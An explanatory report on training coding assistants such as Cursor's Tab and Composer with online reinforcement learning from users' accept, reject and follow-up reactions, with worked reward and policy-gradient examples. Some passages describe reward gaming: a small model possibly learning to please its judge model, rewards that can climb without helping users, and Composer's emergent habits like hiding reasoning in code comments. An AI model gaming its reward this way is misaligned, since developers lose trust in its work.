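# Online reinforcement learning from accepted code edits and other user reactions

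## What does it mean to train a coding assistant on its users' reactions?

Online reinforcement learning from user reactions trains a coding assistant on what its users do with its output. A coding assistant is a program that writes or changes software for a developer, usually using a large language model, a neural network that produces text piece by piece. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model tries different outputs, each output receives a score, and training shifts the model towards the outputs that scored well. The scores often come from automatic tests or from people hired to judge the outputs, but in the online form they come from ordinary users at work. The company soon gives those users the updated model, and their reactions supply the next round of scores.

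Tab, the completion model in the code editor Cursor, is one of the two best documented cases. As a developer types, grey text appears after her cursor with a guess at the rest of the line. If she presses the Tab key, the text becomes part of her file, and if she types something else, it disappears. Either way, the editor can record what the model proposed, the surrounding code and her response. The training system then turns her response into a number. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, Jackson and Kravtsov, 2025) gives a simplified scheme in which an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25 and showing nothing scores 0. The system pools her scores with those of many other users and adjusts the model, and a few hours later she may be working with a slightly different version.

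She has not rated anything. Researchers call this kind of evidence implicit feedback, meaning what a user does with an output rather than a rating she is asked for. Cursor also collects ratings, through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and written comments, according to *Recursive Model Improvement*, a conference talk by a Cursor engineer (Robinson, 2026). But a rating takes effort, whereas every suggestion that appears on screen gets some reaction. Jain puts Tab's traffic at over 400 million requests a day, a company figure that nobody outside has checked. It includes the many requests after which the model shows nothing.

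Besides providing volume, live use removes the need to simulate developers. Companies mostly train coding models with simulated RL, in constructed environments where tests or graders replace real users. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, published by Cursor in March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that engineers can imitate a developer's computer quite faithfully but have much more trouble imitating the developer.

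### From a key press to a new model

The number attached to an output is the reward, and training aims to raise its average. The policy is the model viewed as a rule that gives each possible output a probability in each situation. In the half-written function above, the policy might give one continuation a probability of 60%, a second one 10% and showing nothing 20%, with the remainder spread over less likely text. Because the model picks among these with some randomness, different users in similar situations see different suggestions, and their reactions show which ones do better. A policy gradient method then makes the sampled outputs with a high reward more probable and those with a low reward less probable. The method can score only outputs the model has tried, so no reward can directly raise the probability of a better continuation that no user has seen.

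Each round of updates produces a checkpoint, a saved version of the model's weights (the numbers inside the network that determine its behaviour). Data is on-policy when it comes from the version the company is updating, and off-policy when it comes from an older one. The basic policy gradient calculation assumes that the current model produced the samples. Suppose an earlier checkpoint kept proposing long blocks of code, users kept rejecting them, and the current checkpoint has stopped. The old rejections concern a mistake the model no longer makes, and contain little information about its current mistakes. Jain's answer is to deploy each new checkpoint to users and gather fresh reactions to it.

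A single press of the Tab key has almost no effect on training. Jackson and colleagues describe the training signal as noisy even when the data is on-policy, and say that progress requires large batches. The assistant also does not learn an individual developer's taste. Each reaction changes weights that serve everyone, so each developer's habits slightly influence what the others see. In March 2026 Cursor was still only exploring versions of its agent model for particular organisations.

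### Completions, edits and agents

A user's possible reactions depend on what the product offers her. An inline completion is code proposed at the cursor, which she accepts by pressing a key. A next-edit suggestion is a proposed change to existing code, near the cursor or elsewhere in the project. Visual Studio Code's *Building the new GitHub Copilot Inline Suggestions Model* (2026) illustrates the difference with a program about feeding penguins, in which the developer has typed `class Fa`. A completion model can only add to what is there, so it proposes `FastingPenguin`. A model that can edit proposes replacing `Fa` with `Fish`, which fits the program better. GitHub Copilot, the assistant built into that editor, used to have separate models for completions, nearby edits and distant edits. In September 2026, its engineers reported that they had merged the three into one. Tab also makes both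 kinds of suggestion. Jain describes it as predicting the user's next action anywhere in the codebase.

A coding agent carries out a request in many steps, reading files, editing them and running commands. A developer might ask it to find out why an export fails on large files and fix it, then return to a finished set of changes. Composer is Cursor's agent model, and Robinson says that by mid-2026 the vast majority of the company's revenue came from agent use.

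User reactions are harder to train on when the assistant is an agent than when it only offers completions. A completion is one short output that gets one reaction almost at once. An agent's work on a single request can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens (the word fragments in which language models read and write), as Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* points out, and a single score for all of it shows little about which step helped or hurt. A complaint at the end might concern a file the agent misread near the beginning, or just the tone of its summary.

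### What users leave behind

Developers leave more evidence after their first reaction. They commit sets of changes, which means saving them to the project's history. To add changes to code that a team shares, they usually open a pull request, a proposal that colleagues can review and merge or turn down. A company with access to these events could use any of them as a reward. The table lists seven candidate rewards and the rough order of magnitude of each one's delay.

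| Signal | Usual delay | What it might show | An innocent reason it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | Seconds for a completion, minutes or more for an agent's edit | The code was what the developer wanted, or close to it | She took it as a rough draft and means to rewrite most of it |
| Rejection | Seconds for a completion, minutes or more for an agent's edit | The code was wrong or unhelpful | It appeared while she was in the middle of another thought |
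| No response | Seconds for a completion, hours for an agent | The output did not merit attention | She had looked away from the screen |
| Later deletion | Minutes to months | The code was faulty | The team dropped the feature it belonged to |
| Dissatisfied follow-up message | Minutes to an hour | The agent misunderstood or failed | Her original request left out something important |
| Commit | Minutes to days | The code was good enough to keep | She saves everything at the end of the day, finished or not |
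| Merged pull request | Hours to weeks | A colleague found the change acceptable | The colleague repaired the agent's code before merging it |

Developers tend to accept only a minority of completions. *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (2025) cites a deployment at the company ZoomInfo in which developers accepted only about a third of Copilot's suggestions. How a training system treats the rest therefore matters a lot. Jain's simplified scheme bases the reward on whether the user accepted the suggestion and has no separate value for no reaction, so it presumably penalizes a suggestion the user never noticed as much as one they read and disliked.

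There is some direct evidence that rejections can have little to do with the code. *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* (2025) describes a two-month trial with nine professional developers in which the researchers adapted the timing of suggestions to the developer's behaviour. Acceptance rose from 4.9% to 18.6%, and the share of suggestions that developers dismissed instantly fell from 8.3% to 0.36%. Nine people are too few to establish the size of the effect, but the result suggests that not every rejection is a judgment on the code. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) found, in large-scale industrial data, that accepted and rejected suggestions also differ by the developer's habits, the project's preferences and the immediate state of the code and editor. A rejection gets the same reward of −0.25 whatever the reason for it. Averaging over many users will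 cancel out accidents, such as a glance away from the screen, but not tendencies that most users share.

The slower signals have a different drawback, since they can arrive after the model has changed. Jackson and colleagues say that Cursor could ship a new Composer checkpoint as often as every five hours. At that pace, if a team merges a pull request a week after the agent wrote the code, the merge is a reaction to a model more than thirty versions old. Composer's users usually responded within an hour of a proposed edit, soon enough for their reactions to be used in the next update. Cursor has not published the formula for Composer's reward. Jackson and colleagues say that part of it comes from the edits the model makes, and they report two of the signals in the table, lasting edits and dissatisfied follow-ups, as results of a test on users.

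### What counts as an online loop

In an online loop, a company repeatedly deploys a checkpoint, collects users' reactions to it, uses those reactions to update the weights, and deploys the result. Many other practices also involve user reactions, and three of them illustrate what this definition excludes.

According to Jain, the programmer Parth Thakkar found a filter inside GitHub Copilot in 2022 that had been trained on acceptance logs. It was a small statistical model with 11 inputs, including the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. Copilot showed no suggestion when the filter's score fell below 15%. It is not known what GitHub trained the filter to predict, but Jain guesses that it was the chance of acceptance. Later research has produced more elaborate filters, including a personalised one in *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated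 Code Suggestions*. Such a filter changes what developers see and can raise the accept rate (the share of shown suggestions that users accept), but it doesn't change the model that writes the code, so that model is not in an online loop. The filter itself could be in one if its makers kept updating it on reactions to the suggestions it let through.

Yearly retraining on the same logs is harder to exclude, because the company does deploy a model, collect reactions, change the weights and deploy again. The difference is how much the model changes before users react to it. A yearly training run makes many small updates on one fixed dataset. After the first few, the model in training is no longer the one whose suggestions users accepted or rejected, and no new reactions arrive to correct it until the next release. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*, from July 2026, describes something close to this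 periodic retraining. The training data included trillions of tokens from Cursor, among them records of developers working with agents, and a named release followed. Users' behaviour helped to shape that model without a feedback loop. The boundary is a matter of degree, since even Jackson and colleagues claim only that their data is "fully or almost-fully on-policy", and a company that updated its model once a week would fall somewhere in between.

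The remaining case is an A/B test, in which a company randomly gives users one of two versions and compares the results. If both models are already trained and the company simply keeps the one that users prefer, their reactions don't change either model's weights. Robinson describes a more involved version, which he calls an "outer loop". Cursor compares checkpoints in A/B tests and sorts complaints by type, and its staff use what they learn to write better evaluations and harder training problems for later models. The reactions affect those models' weights indirectly, through the problems the company sets, whereas in an online loop as defined here, the reaction itself supplies the reward.

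### Cursor, SpaceX and Grok Build

SpaceX bought Cursor after Cursor had described how it trained Tab and Composer. Cursor has confirmed the acquisition, and Verdict (2026), citing a regulatory filing, reports that the $60 billion purchase took effect on 14 August 2026. Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reports that the product was renamed Grok Build on 30 November. This report uses the name Cursor when discussing the two training loops because the accounts of them were published under that name.

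It is uncertain whether the loops still run. The May 2026 announcement of Composer 2.5 describes at some length how the model was trained with artificial tasks and written hints at the points where it went wrong, but does not mention updates from live users. The Grok 4.5 announcement does not mention them either, although it promises that Composer 2.5 will remain available. Robinson's talk covers user feedback in some detail but leaves out the cycle of a few hours. Exame (2026) reported in December that SpaceX had brought the product and model teams together and that the documentation still listed Composer, which shows that the model is available but not how the company now updates it. These omissions are weak evidence that the practice has ended, because release announcements focus on what is new. The only firm dates are those on Cursor's own descriptions, September 2025 for Tab and March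 2026 for Composer.

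## How does a completion model learn from accepted and rejected suggestions?

A completion model that proposes something after every keystroke is tiring even if many of its proposals are good, because each wrong one interrupts the developer. Cursor therefore trained Tab on when to make a suggestion as well as what to suggest. Jain points out that a more capable model would still need to learn this, since the code on screen sometimes doesn't contain enough information to tell what the developer will do next. For example, a developer who has just opened a blank line between two finished functions might write a third function, add a comment or delete the line. Cursor used the reward to teach the Tab model itself to stop producing bad suggestions, instead of adding a separate filter like GitHub Copilot's.

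### A reward with a threshold in it

Suppose the designers want the model to show a suggestion whenever the developer's chance of accepting it is at least 25%. Jain's three rewards of 0.75, −0.25 and 0 produce this behaviour. If p is the chance of acceptance, the expected reward of showing the suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Showing nothing earns 0, so showing a suggestion is better only when p, the chance that the user accepts it, is above 0.25. A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance earns 0.15 on average, and one with a 20% chance loses 0.05.

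The same construction works for any threshold t. With rewards of 1 − t for acceptance, −t for rejection and 0 for silence, the expected reward of showing a suggestion is (1 − t)p − t(1 − p), which simplifies to p − t. The choice of t therefore sets how often the model shows suggestions. It also sets how many rejections one acceptance offsets, which is nine at t = 0.1, three at t = 0.25 and one at t = 0.5. The designers have to choose t themselves, because the right value depends on how much an unwanted suggestion bothers a developer and can't be determined from acceptance data.

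The threshold is the lowest chance of acceptance at which a single suggestion is worth showing, while the accept rate is an average over everything shown, so Jain's description of the result as a policy that "targets a particular accept rate" is easy to misread. Suppose three situations are equally common, and the model's best suggestion has a 10% chance of acceptance in the first, 30% in the second and 80% in the third. With t = 0.25, the ideal model shows suggestions in the second and third, and its accept rate is 55%. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) derives the same relation for models that can either answer a question or abstain. Under ideal behaviour, accuracy on the questions answered is at least the threshold and can be well above it. So nobody could work out Cursor's threshold from its accept rate alone.

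The differences between the rewards matter more than their particular values. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a 2025 paper about models that guess when they should admit ignorance, proposes the same rule for grading exams. It gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a mistake. Multiplying these scores by 1 − t produces the rewards above. Adding 0.25 to each of Jain's three rewards also leaves the decision unchanged and may make them easier to grasp: 1 for acceptance, 0 for rejection and a guaranteed 0.25 for showing nothing.

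All this describes a model that maximizes its reward perfectly. He and colleagues tested how closely a real model comes to this ideal. They trained a small language model on mathematics and knowledge questions, with the threshold stated in each prompt. When they raised the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of questions on which the model abstained rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the rest rose from about 68% to 81%, averaged over eight benchmarks. The model had clearly learned to respond to the threshold, but its accuracy was still below the required 90%, so it answered many questions on which it should have abstained. A completion model could misjudge its chances in the same way, and a developer's next action may be harder to predict than whether an answer is correct.

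### The policy gradient theorem

The reward specifies which behaviour is better, but training still has to work out how to change the model's weights. This is awkward because no formula connects the weights to the developer's key press. If one did, ordinary calculus would show which way to adjust them. The policy gradient theorem, which Sutton, McAllester and colleagues published in 1999 in a more general form, gets around the problem. In Jain's notation it reads

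∇θ J(θ) = E[ ∇θ log π(a | s, θ) · R(s, a) ]

where s is drawn from P(s) and a from π(a | s, θ).

| Symbol | Meaning | In Tab |
|---|---|---|
| s | The state, or situation | The codebase as it stands when the editor calls the model |
| P(s) | How often each situation occurs | The mix of situations that users bring about as they work |
| a | The action | A particular suggestion, or showing nothing |
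| θ | The weights | All the adjustable numbers in the Tab model |
| π(a given s and θ) | The policy | The probability that the model takes action a in situation s |
| R(s, a) | The reward | 0.75, −0.25 or 0 in the simplified scheme |
| J(θ) | The average reward | What the model earns per request, over all situations and actions |
| ∇θ | The gradient | The direction in which to change the weights to raise a quantity fastest |
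| E | The expectation | An average over situations and over the model's own actions |

The proof of the theorem starts from the average reward in a single situation, which is the sum, over all possible actions, of each action's probability times its reward. Only the probabilities depend on the weights. By a standard rule of calculus, a small change in a probability equals the probability times the change in its logarithm. Substituting this into the sum expresses the change in average reward as an average over the actions the model takes, which can be estimated from a record of those actions.

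Cursor can therefore compute the right-hand side from its logs. For each recorded request, the training software computes the change in the weights that would make the recorded action more likely, multiplies it by the reward, and averages the results over the batch. Cursor doesn't need to know the chance of acceptance p or build a model of the developer. Jain presumes that the Tab model develops some internal estimate of whether p exceeds the threshold, but the method doesn't require one.

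A suggestion usually consists of many tokens, and its probability is the product of the tokens' probabilities. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the simplest versions of the method apply a single reward equally to every token. If a developer rejects ten lines of code because of a mistake in the ninth, the update makes the other nine lines less likely too. Only averaging over many suggestions corrects this, because good lines also appear in suggestions that other people accept.

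### One update, worked through

The smallest possible case has one situation and one possible suggestion, which the model shows with probability 0.5. It is convenient to follow the log-odds of showing, meaning the logarithm of the probability of showing divided by the probability of not showing. The log-odds are 0 at a probability of 0.5, positive above it and negative below it. If q is the probability of showing, the gradient of the average reward with respect to the log-odds is

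q(1 − q)(p − t)

With q = 0.5, the first part is 0.25. At p = 0.2, the expected reward of showing is −0.05, so the gradient is −0.0125 and training makes the model show the suggestion less often. At p = 0.4, the expected reward is 0.15, so the gradient is 0.0375 and the model shows it more often. If the update changed the log-odds by exactly the gradient, the probability of showing would go from 50% to about 49.7% at p = 0.2 and to about 50.9% at p = 0.4.

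The training software doesn't have access to p, only to individual reactions. In this example, each acceptance contributes 0.375 to the estimate (half of 0.75), each rejection contributes −0.125, and each occasion on which the model showed nothing contributes 0. At p = 0.4, the expected result of 100 occasions is 20 acceptances, 30 rejections and 50 occasions with nothing shown. The contributions add up to 3.75, or 0.0375 per occasion, which matches the formula. At p = 0.2, the expected result is 10 acceptances and 40 rejections, which gives −0.0125 per occasion.

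The individual contributions are much larger than their average, so it takes many of them to estimate it. At p = 0.4, it takes roughly 90 occasions for the average to be two standard errors from zero, the usual rough standard for telling a real effect from chance. At p = 0.2, which is closer to the threshold, it takes more than 500. The same situation hardly ever recurs in real training, so the network has to combine evidence from similar situations. This is one reason such a loop suits a product with hundreds of millions of requests a day and would work badly for a small team training on its own reactions. Lambert describes a common way to reduce the noise, which is to subtract a baseline, such as the average reward, from every reward before computing the update. This doesn't change the expected gradient as long as the baseline doesn't depend on the action taken. Cursor has not said whether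 it uses a baseline for Tab.

### Why the samples must come from the current model

Old reactions may carry little information about the current model, and they can push it in the wrong direction if the training software treats them as fresh, because the average in the theorem is over the actions of the model being updated.

Suppose there are two possible suggestions, A and B, and a developer would accept A 40% of the time and B 30% of the time. With t = 0.25, both are worth showing, and A is better. The model gives each option a score and turns the scores into probabilities. The table shows how the average update would change each score, first with data from the current model and then with data from an older checkpoint that mostly showed B.

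| Option | Expected reward | Probability now | Change from fresh data | Probability in the old checkpoint | Change from old data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion A | 0.15 | 40% | +0.032 | 10% | −0.007 |
| Suggestion B | 0.05 | 20% | −0.004 | 80% | +0.029 |
| Show nothing | 0 | 40% | −0.028 | 10% | −0.022 |

Training on fresh data correctly raises the probability of A. It slightly lowers the probability of B, even though B's expected reward is positive, because that reward is below the model's current average of 0.07. Training on the old data raises B and lowers A because the older checkpoint showed B eight times as often, giving B a higher total reward despite its lower reward per showing.

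Lambert explains the standard correction, which is to multiply each sample by the action's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that produced the data. Each reaction to A would then have a weight of 4 and each reaction to B a weight of 1/4, which makes the estimate correct on average. But the estimate is noisier because it depends heavily on a few reactions to A, and reweighting cannot provide data on suggestions that the old checkpoint never made. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used training algorithm, therefore limits the ratio's effect, which lets it reuse data from a model only slightly older than the current one.

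Jain says the method "only works" with samples from the policy being optimized. That is strictly true of the plain formula, but the corrected versions tolerate a small difference between that policy and the one that produced the samples. Cursor kept this difference small by deploying frequently, with each cycle taking one and a half to two hours in September 2025.

### Why a silent model learns nothing

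Because of the factor q(1 − q) in the worked example, if the model never shows a suggestion in some situation, q is 0 and so is the gradient, even if developers would accept the suggestion nine times out of ten. Every occasion earns a reward of 0, so the model has no differences in reward to learn from. This is a general property of the method. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) states that any policy that always makes the same choice has a zero gradient, whether or not that choice is the best one.

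Language models rarely give an option a probability of exactly zero, but rarely showing a suggestion is almost as bad as never showing one. With p = 0.9, the gradient at q = 0.01 is about 25 times smaller than at q = 0.5. *Analysis of an Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies* (Garg, 2021) reports that once a model has concentrated its probability on a poor choice, the usual estimators need many updates to move it away. It mentions two ways this can happen: a bad starting point, and a change in the environment after the model has settled. For a completion model, that change could be a new version of a programming library. Suppose Tab had learned to show nothing around the old version because its guesses were usually wrong. If the new version were more predictable, Tab would still rarely show developers the suggestions whose acceptance could correct it.

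A completion model gets feedback only on the suggestions it shows, a setting theorists call apple tasting. *Apple Tasting Revisited* (2021) describes someone who judges apples by their appearance and learns whether one is bad only by biting into it, after which it can't be sold. In *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026), the learner predicts 1 or 0 for each item and receives the true label only if it predicted 1. Showing a suggestion corresponds to predicting 1. Rejections therefore correct a model that shows too many suggestions, but if it shows too few, there is no data on the withheld ones that users would have accepted.

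Two things reduce this problem. The model uses the same weights in all situations, so acceptances in similar code can also make it more likely to show a suggestion here. The model also picks its actions with some randomness, so it will occasionally show a suggestion that it usually withholds. A company could guarantee a minimum amount of this exploration, but users would then see some suggestions that it expects them to reject. Jain says that policy gradient methods let the policy behave randomly, but doesn't say how random Tab is or whether it has such a minimum.

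The code that a developer goes on to write herself is also evidence, and it exists even when the editor shows no suggestion. Academic work on completion often uses this code as a reference. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, describes three systems that do. RLCoder rewards retrieving context that makes the real code easier for a model to predict, IRCoCo trains a second model to estimate how closely a completion resembles the real code, and CoLT uses the real code to build pairs of better and worse completions. These rewards can score a suggestion that no user has seen, but they tend to penalize a good alternative for being worded differently, and they don't measure whether the developer would have welcomed the interruption.

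### What Cursor has not published

Jain says the real reward is more complicated than the simplified scheme because it also accounts for the size of a suggestion and the possibility of jumping to other places in the code and showing more suggestions there. Cursor has not published the formula.

Size would presumably matter because, under the simple scheme, an accepted closing bracket earns the same reward as an accepted ten-line function. If developers accept the bracket 95% of the time and the function 40% of the time, the expected rewards are 0.70 and 0.15, although the function saves far more typing. Training on acceptance alone would therefore favor small, obvious additions. That would have worked against Cursor's long-running effort to make Tab's edits larger. Kravtsov and Jackson (2025) wrote in *A new Tab model* that the version released in January 2025 suggested stretches of changes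 more than ten times longer than those from the original model of March 2024.

Jumps, which Kravtsov and Jackson define as suggestions for where to move next, are harder to fit into this scheme. If a developer renames a variable in one function, Tab might offer to take her to the next place that uses the old name. The jump changes no code, so its value comes from the edit that follows. But the formula above treats each suggestion as a separate decision and assumes that the distribution of situations, P(s), is fixed. In a real editing session, an accepted suggestion changes the file, which affects what the model sees next. One way to handle this would be to credit a jump with the suggestions that come after it. Jain's description is compatible with that approach but doesn't show how Cursor divides the credit.

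Cursor has also not given the batch size, the model size, the number of updates or the exact rule for counting a suggestion as rejected. An outside team could build something similar from the description but could not repeat the experiment.

### Reading the reported result

According to Jain, the new Tab model makes 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and has a 28% higher accept rate. These are Cursor's own figures, and it did not publish the accept rates themselves or how it compared the models. The 28% is probably relative, since a chart caption uses the phrase "percentage improvement". For example, a rate of 30% would rise to 38.4%, not 58%.

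If both models had the same number of opportunities to suggest something, developers accepted about 1% more suggestions from the new model (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). The number of rejected suggestions depends on the old model's accept rate, which has to be assumed. The next table uses 30% and starts from 1,000 suggestions by the old model.

| | Old model | New model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shown | 1,000 | 790 | −21% |
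| Accepted | 300 | 303 | +1% |
| Rejected | 700 | 487 | −30% |

If the old accept rate were 15%, rejections would fall by about 25%, and if it were 50%, they would fall by about 43%. In each case, the developer benefits mostly from being interrupted by fewer unwanted suggestions, and hardly at all from accepting more of them. This was Cursor's aim, since the post presents low accept rates as a problem of distraction. A reward can also climb while the amount of accepted code stays nearly flat. Under the table's assumptions and the simplified reward, for example, the total reward rises from 50 to about 106.

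Judging by the figures, the new model may have learned to make better suggestions as well as fewer. If it had made the same suggestions as the old model but withheld 21% of them, all of which developers would have rejected, the accept rate would have risen by a factor of 1/0.79, or just under 27%. The reported rise is 28%. A real model would also withhold some suggestions that developers would have accepted, so the new one must have made up for those with better suggestions elsewhere. This inference relies on rounded percentages and assumes that both models had equal opportunities to make suggestions. It would also fail if, for example, the new model's suggestions were shorter and therefore easier to accept, and the post doesn't give their length.

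### RLinf's open reproduction

The closest thing to an outside check came about five weeks later from the team behind RLinf, an open-source system for running reinforcement learning. The team's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a version of the loop built around Continue, an open-source coding assistant for Visual Studio Code. Continue didn't report users' reactions, so the team modified it to send a positive label if the user presses Tab, and a negative one if she doesn't press it within 10 seconds or makes some other edit.

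This rule fills in a detail that Cursor didn't specify, and such details can matter a lot. If a developer spends 11 seconds carefully reading a long suggestion, the training software counts it as rejected. It apparently does the same when a developer likes a suggestion but types it out by hand.

The model was Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, a small open model with 1.5 billion weights, which receives the code before and after the cursor and fills in the middle. To train on live reactions, RLinf used PPO without the usual second network that estimates how much reward to expect. It ruled out group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular alternative, because GRPO samples several outputs for the same input and scores each relative to the others, while a live request has only one output and one reaction. GRPO might also have interfered with a threshold reward. He and colleagues show that its usual step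 of dividing by the spread of the scores removes the effect of the threshold t whenever a group contains only two different scores. This would happen if a developer accepted some suggestions and rejected others, and the model never stayed silent.

But RLinf did not have enough users to run the loop, so the team used another language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, to rate each completion from 0 to 10 instead. The team trained the small model on 3,000 samples of Python code and tested it on about 1,000 others. Its average test score rose from 4.532 to 6.897, a gain of 52%. The 32-billion-weight model from the same series scored 6.545 without this training.

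It is unclear which algorithm produced that score. The 2025 report presents it as a result of online RL but also mentions an offline experiment with GRPO, and the project's instructions, RLinf's *Online RL for Code Completion Agent*, use PPO with live feedback and GRPO with simulated feedback. In either case, the judge's ratings seem to have been used as both the reward and the test. Part of the gain may therefore come from the small model learning to produce what DeepSeek rates highly, which the larger model was not trained to do. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the small model writes better completions for people.

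The experiment shows that the software works and that a small completion model can learn from a single score per output. It doesn't test Cursor's main idea, because RLinf describes no option to show nothing, so there is no threshold to learn. RLinf planned to compare accept rates in an A/B test before deployment and said in October 2025 that it was preparing trials in real products. Its list of project news through July 2026 includes no result with real users.

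## How is the method applied to agents that edit files and run commands?

Suppose a developer asks an agent why an export fails on large files. The agent searches the project, opens four files, edits two, runs the tests, reads an error message, edits again and writes a summary. Twenty minutes later she replies, "This works, but why did you change the login page?" The training software has to turn her reply into a number and decide which of the agent's actions the number applies to, whereas a key press accepting or rejecting a code completion is easy to score and applies to a single suggestion.

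### One reaction for many steps

The policy gradient covers this case with one change to the formula. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) calls an agent's whole attempt at a request a rollout. The model starts from a prompt x and takes an action a₁, which contains one or more tool calls (requests to programs such as a file reader or a terminal). It receives the response y₁, takes the next action, and continues until it stops. Each action depends on everything before it. The probability of the whole series is the product of the actions' probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum, and the gradient of the average reward becomes

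∇θ J(θ) = E[ R · Σᵢ ∇θ log π(aᵢ | x, a₁, y₁, …, aᵢ₋₁, yᵢ₋₁) ]

The reward R multiplies the whole sum, so every action receives the same score. If the software classifies the developer's message as satisfied, training makes both the correct fix and the unwanted change to the login page more likely. If it classifies the message as dissatisfied, training makes both less likely. Working out which steps deserve the reward is called the credit assignment problem.

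Averaging over many sessions eventually solves this problem, as it does for the good lines in a rejected completion, but the number of sessions needed grows quickly as the effect of a mistake shrinks. For example, if an agent makes a certain mistake in a tenth of its sessions, and the mistake lowers the chance of a good reaction from 70% to 50%, the difference is two standard errors from zero after about 270 sessions. If the agent usually recovers and the chance falls only to 68%, this takes about 24,000 sessions.

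Agents make many such small mistakes. Robinson described single training attempts that include hundreds of tool calls (AI Engineer, 2025). Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, says in Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that credit assignment gets harder as attempts get longer.

### From the editor to a new checkpoint

Cursor calls its live training of Composer "real-time RL". Jackson and colleagues describe a cycle that begins with code in the editor that records what users do and turns it into signals, but they don't list the events it records. Cassano says the company looks for signs that "the user was happy or sad about a particular model generation". When the sign is a written reply, some program has to classify it. A language model would be the obvious choice, but Cursor has not said what it uses.

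Cursor's servers then collect billions of tokens from interactions with the current checkpoint and turn them into rewards. A billion tokens is only 5,000 sessions at 200,000 tokens each, or 50,000 sessions at 20,000 tokens each. Jackson and colleagues say most interactions are still fairly short, so 50,000 is probably closer, but that is still tiny compared with Tab's traffic.

The training software then updates all of the model's weights. Because the updated model might be worse in ways that the rewards don't reflect, Cursor runs it on a set of evaluations before releasing it to users. If there are no significant regressions, Cursor deploys the model, and the five-hour cycle starts again.

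One of the evaluations is CursorBench, which Cursor built from its own engineers' sessions with coding agents. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, its median task changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two widely used public benchmarks, and the median request is only 390 characters long. In one example, the agent gets a short complaint about a retry loop that reports failure after succeeding. It has to compare the code with production logs, which also contain unrelated warnings, to trace the fault to a bug in a build tool.

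Such a test should detect a general loss of coding ability, but it is less suited to detecting a decline that mainly affects beginners or people working in languages that Cursor's engineers rarely use. Jackson and colleagues also don't say how large a regression has to be to count as significant, or whether they compare each new checkpoint only with the previous one. If they do, declines that are each too small to block a release could add up over a few weeks.

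### The test on Composer 1.5

The published evidence that this loop helps comes from an A/B test of Composer 1.5, an earlier version of the agent model. Cursor ran the test in Auto, the setting where the product chooses the model for the user. Jackson and colleagues report three changes but no starting levels, so the last column of the table applies each change to an assumed starting level.

| Measure | Reported change | Illustration |
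|---|---|---|
| The agent's edit persists in the codebase | +2.28% | From 80% to 81.8% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% | From 10% to 9.7% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% | From 60 seconds to 53.8 |

The illustrations are based on relative changes. The latency figure must be relative, and the other two probably are. If so, there were about three fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages per thousand, which few individual developers would notice. The improvement could still be worthwhile across a large user base, particularly if the company can repeat it.

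Cursor has not published sample sizes or confidence intervals either. If 10% of replies were dissatisfied, it would take roughly 70,000 replies to each version to distinguish a change of this size from chance, and more if many came from the same people. Cursor very likely has that much traffic, so a bigger problem is that Jackson and colleagues don't identify the two versions they compared. The gains could come from one five-hour cycle or from several weeks of cycles, which would imply very different rates of progress.

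Edit persistence also depends on when Cursor checks. An edit that survives for ten minutes may only mean that the developer hasn't read it yet, whereas one that lasts a month has probably survived several rounds of work on the same code. The post doesn't give the interval or the reward formula. Without the formula, an outsider can't tell whether the test measured something independent of the training. If the reward already included persistence and dissatisfied replies, the result shows that training improved the measures it was optimizing. That is an achievement with such noisy data, but it is weaker evidence that developers were better off than an independent measure would provide.

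### Training on simulated sessions

Composer learns most of its skills before it reaches this loop. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes training in which each task runs on a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, with the tools the agent would have in Cursor. The model makes a fixed number of attempts at each task and is rewarded for correct, concise code that follows good engineering practice.

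Several attempts at the same task make the reward much more informative, because each attempt can be compared with the average. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25, so each success scores 0.75 above the average and each failure 0.25 below it. If 15 of 16 succeed, each success scores only about 0.06 above the average and the one failure about 0.94 below it, so the model learns most from unexpected results.

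Cursor skips the common step of dividing these differences by their spread. Suppose every attempt in a group is correct, but half score 1.00 and half score 0.98 because of a small difference in style. The scores differ from the average by 0.01 in either direction, and dividing by the spread turns those differences into 1 and −1. A group in which half the attempts work and half fail would give the same values, so training would give a small difference in style as much weight as the difference between working and broken code.

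The model also earns rewards for things a user would notice besides correctness, such as coding style and communication, and penalties for habits such as leaving items on its to-do list unfinished. Cursor's researchers added some of these rewards and penalties during training when they saw new behaviour. At one point the model began to put long stretches of its reasoning into code comments, and at another it stopped using any tool except the terminal.

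They also penalize effort, with a formula that makes extra work cost less the more work the agent has already done:

C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

Here x combines the number of tokens, tool calls and turns, and k and q set the shape of the curve. One more unit of effort increases the penalty by (1 + kx)^(−q). If k = 1 and q = 0.5, the increase is 1 at the start of a task and 0.1 once x has reached 99. An unnecessary search therefore tends to add more to the penalty when the developer wants a variable renamed than when she wants a large feature. The report doesn't give the values of k and q that Cursor used, but it says that the model learned to save effort by making several tool calls at once.

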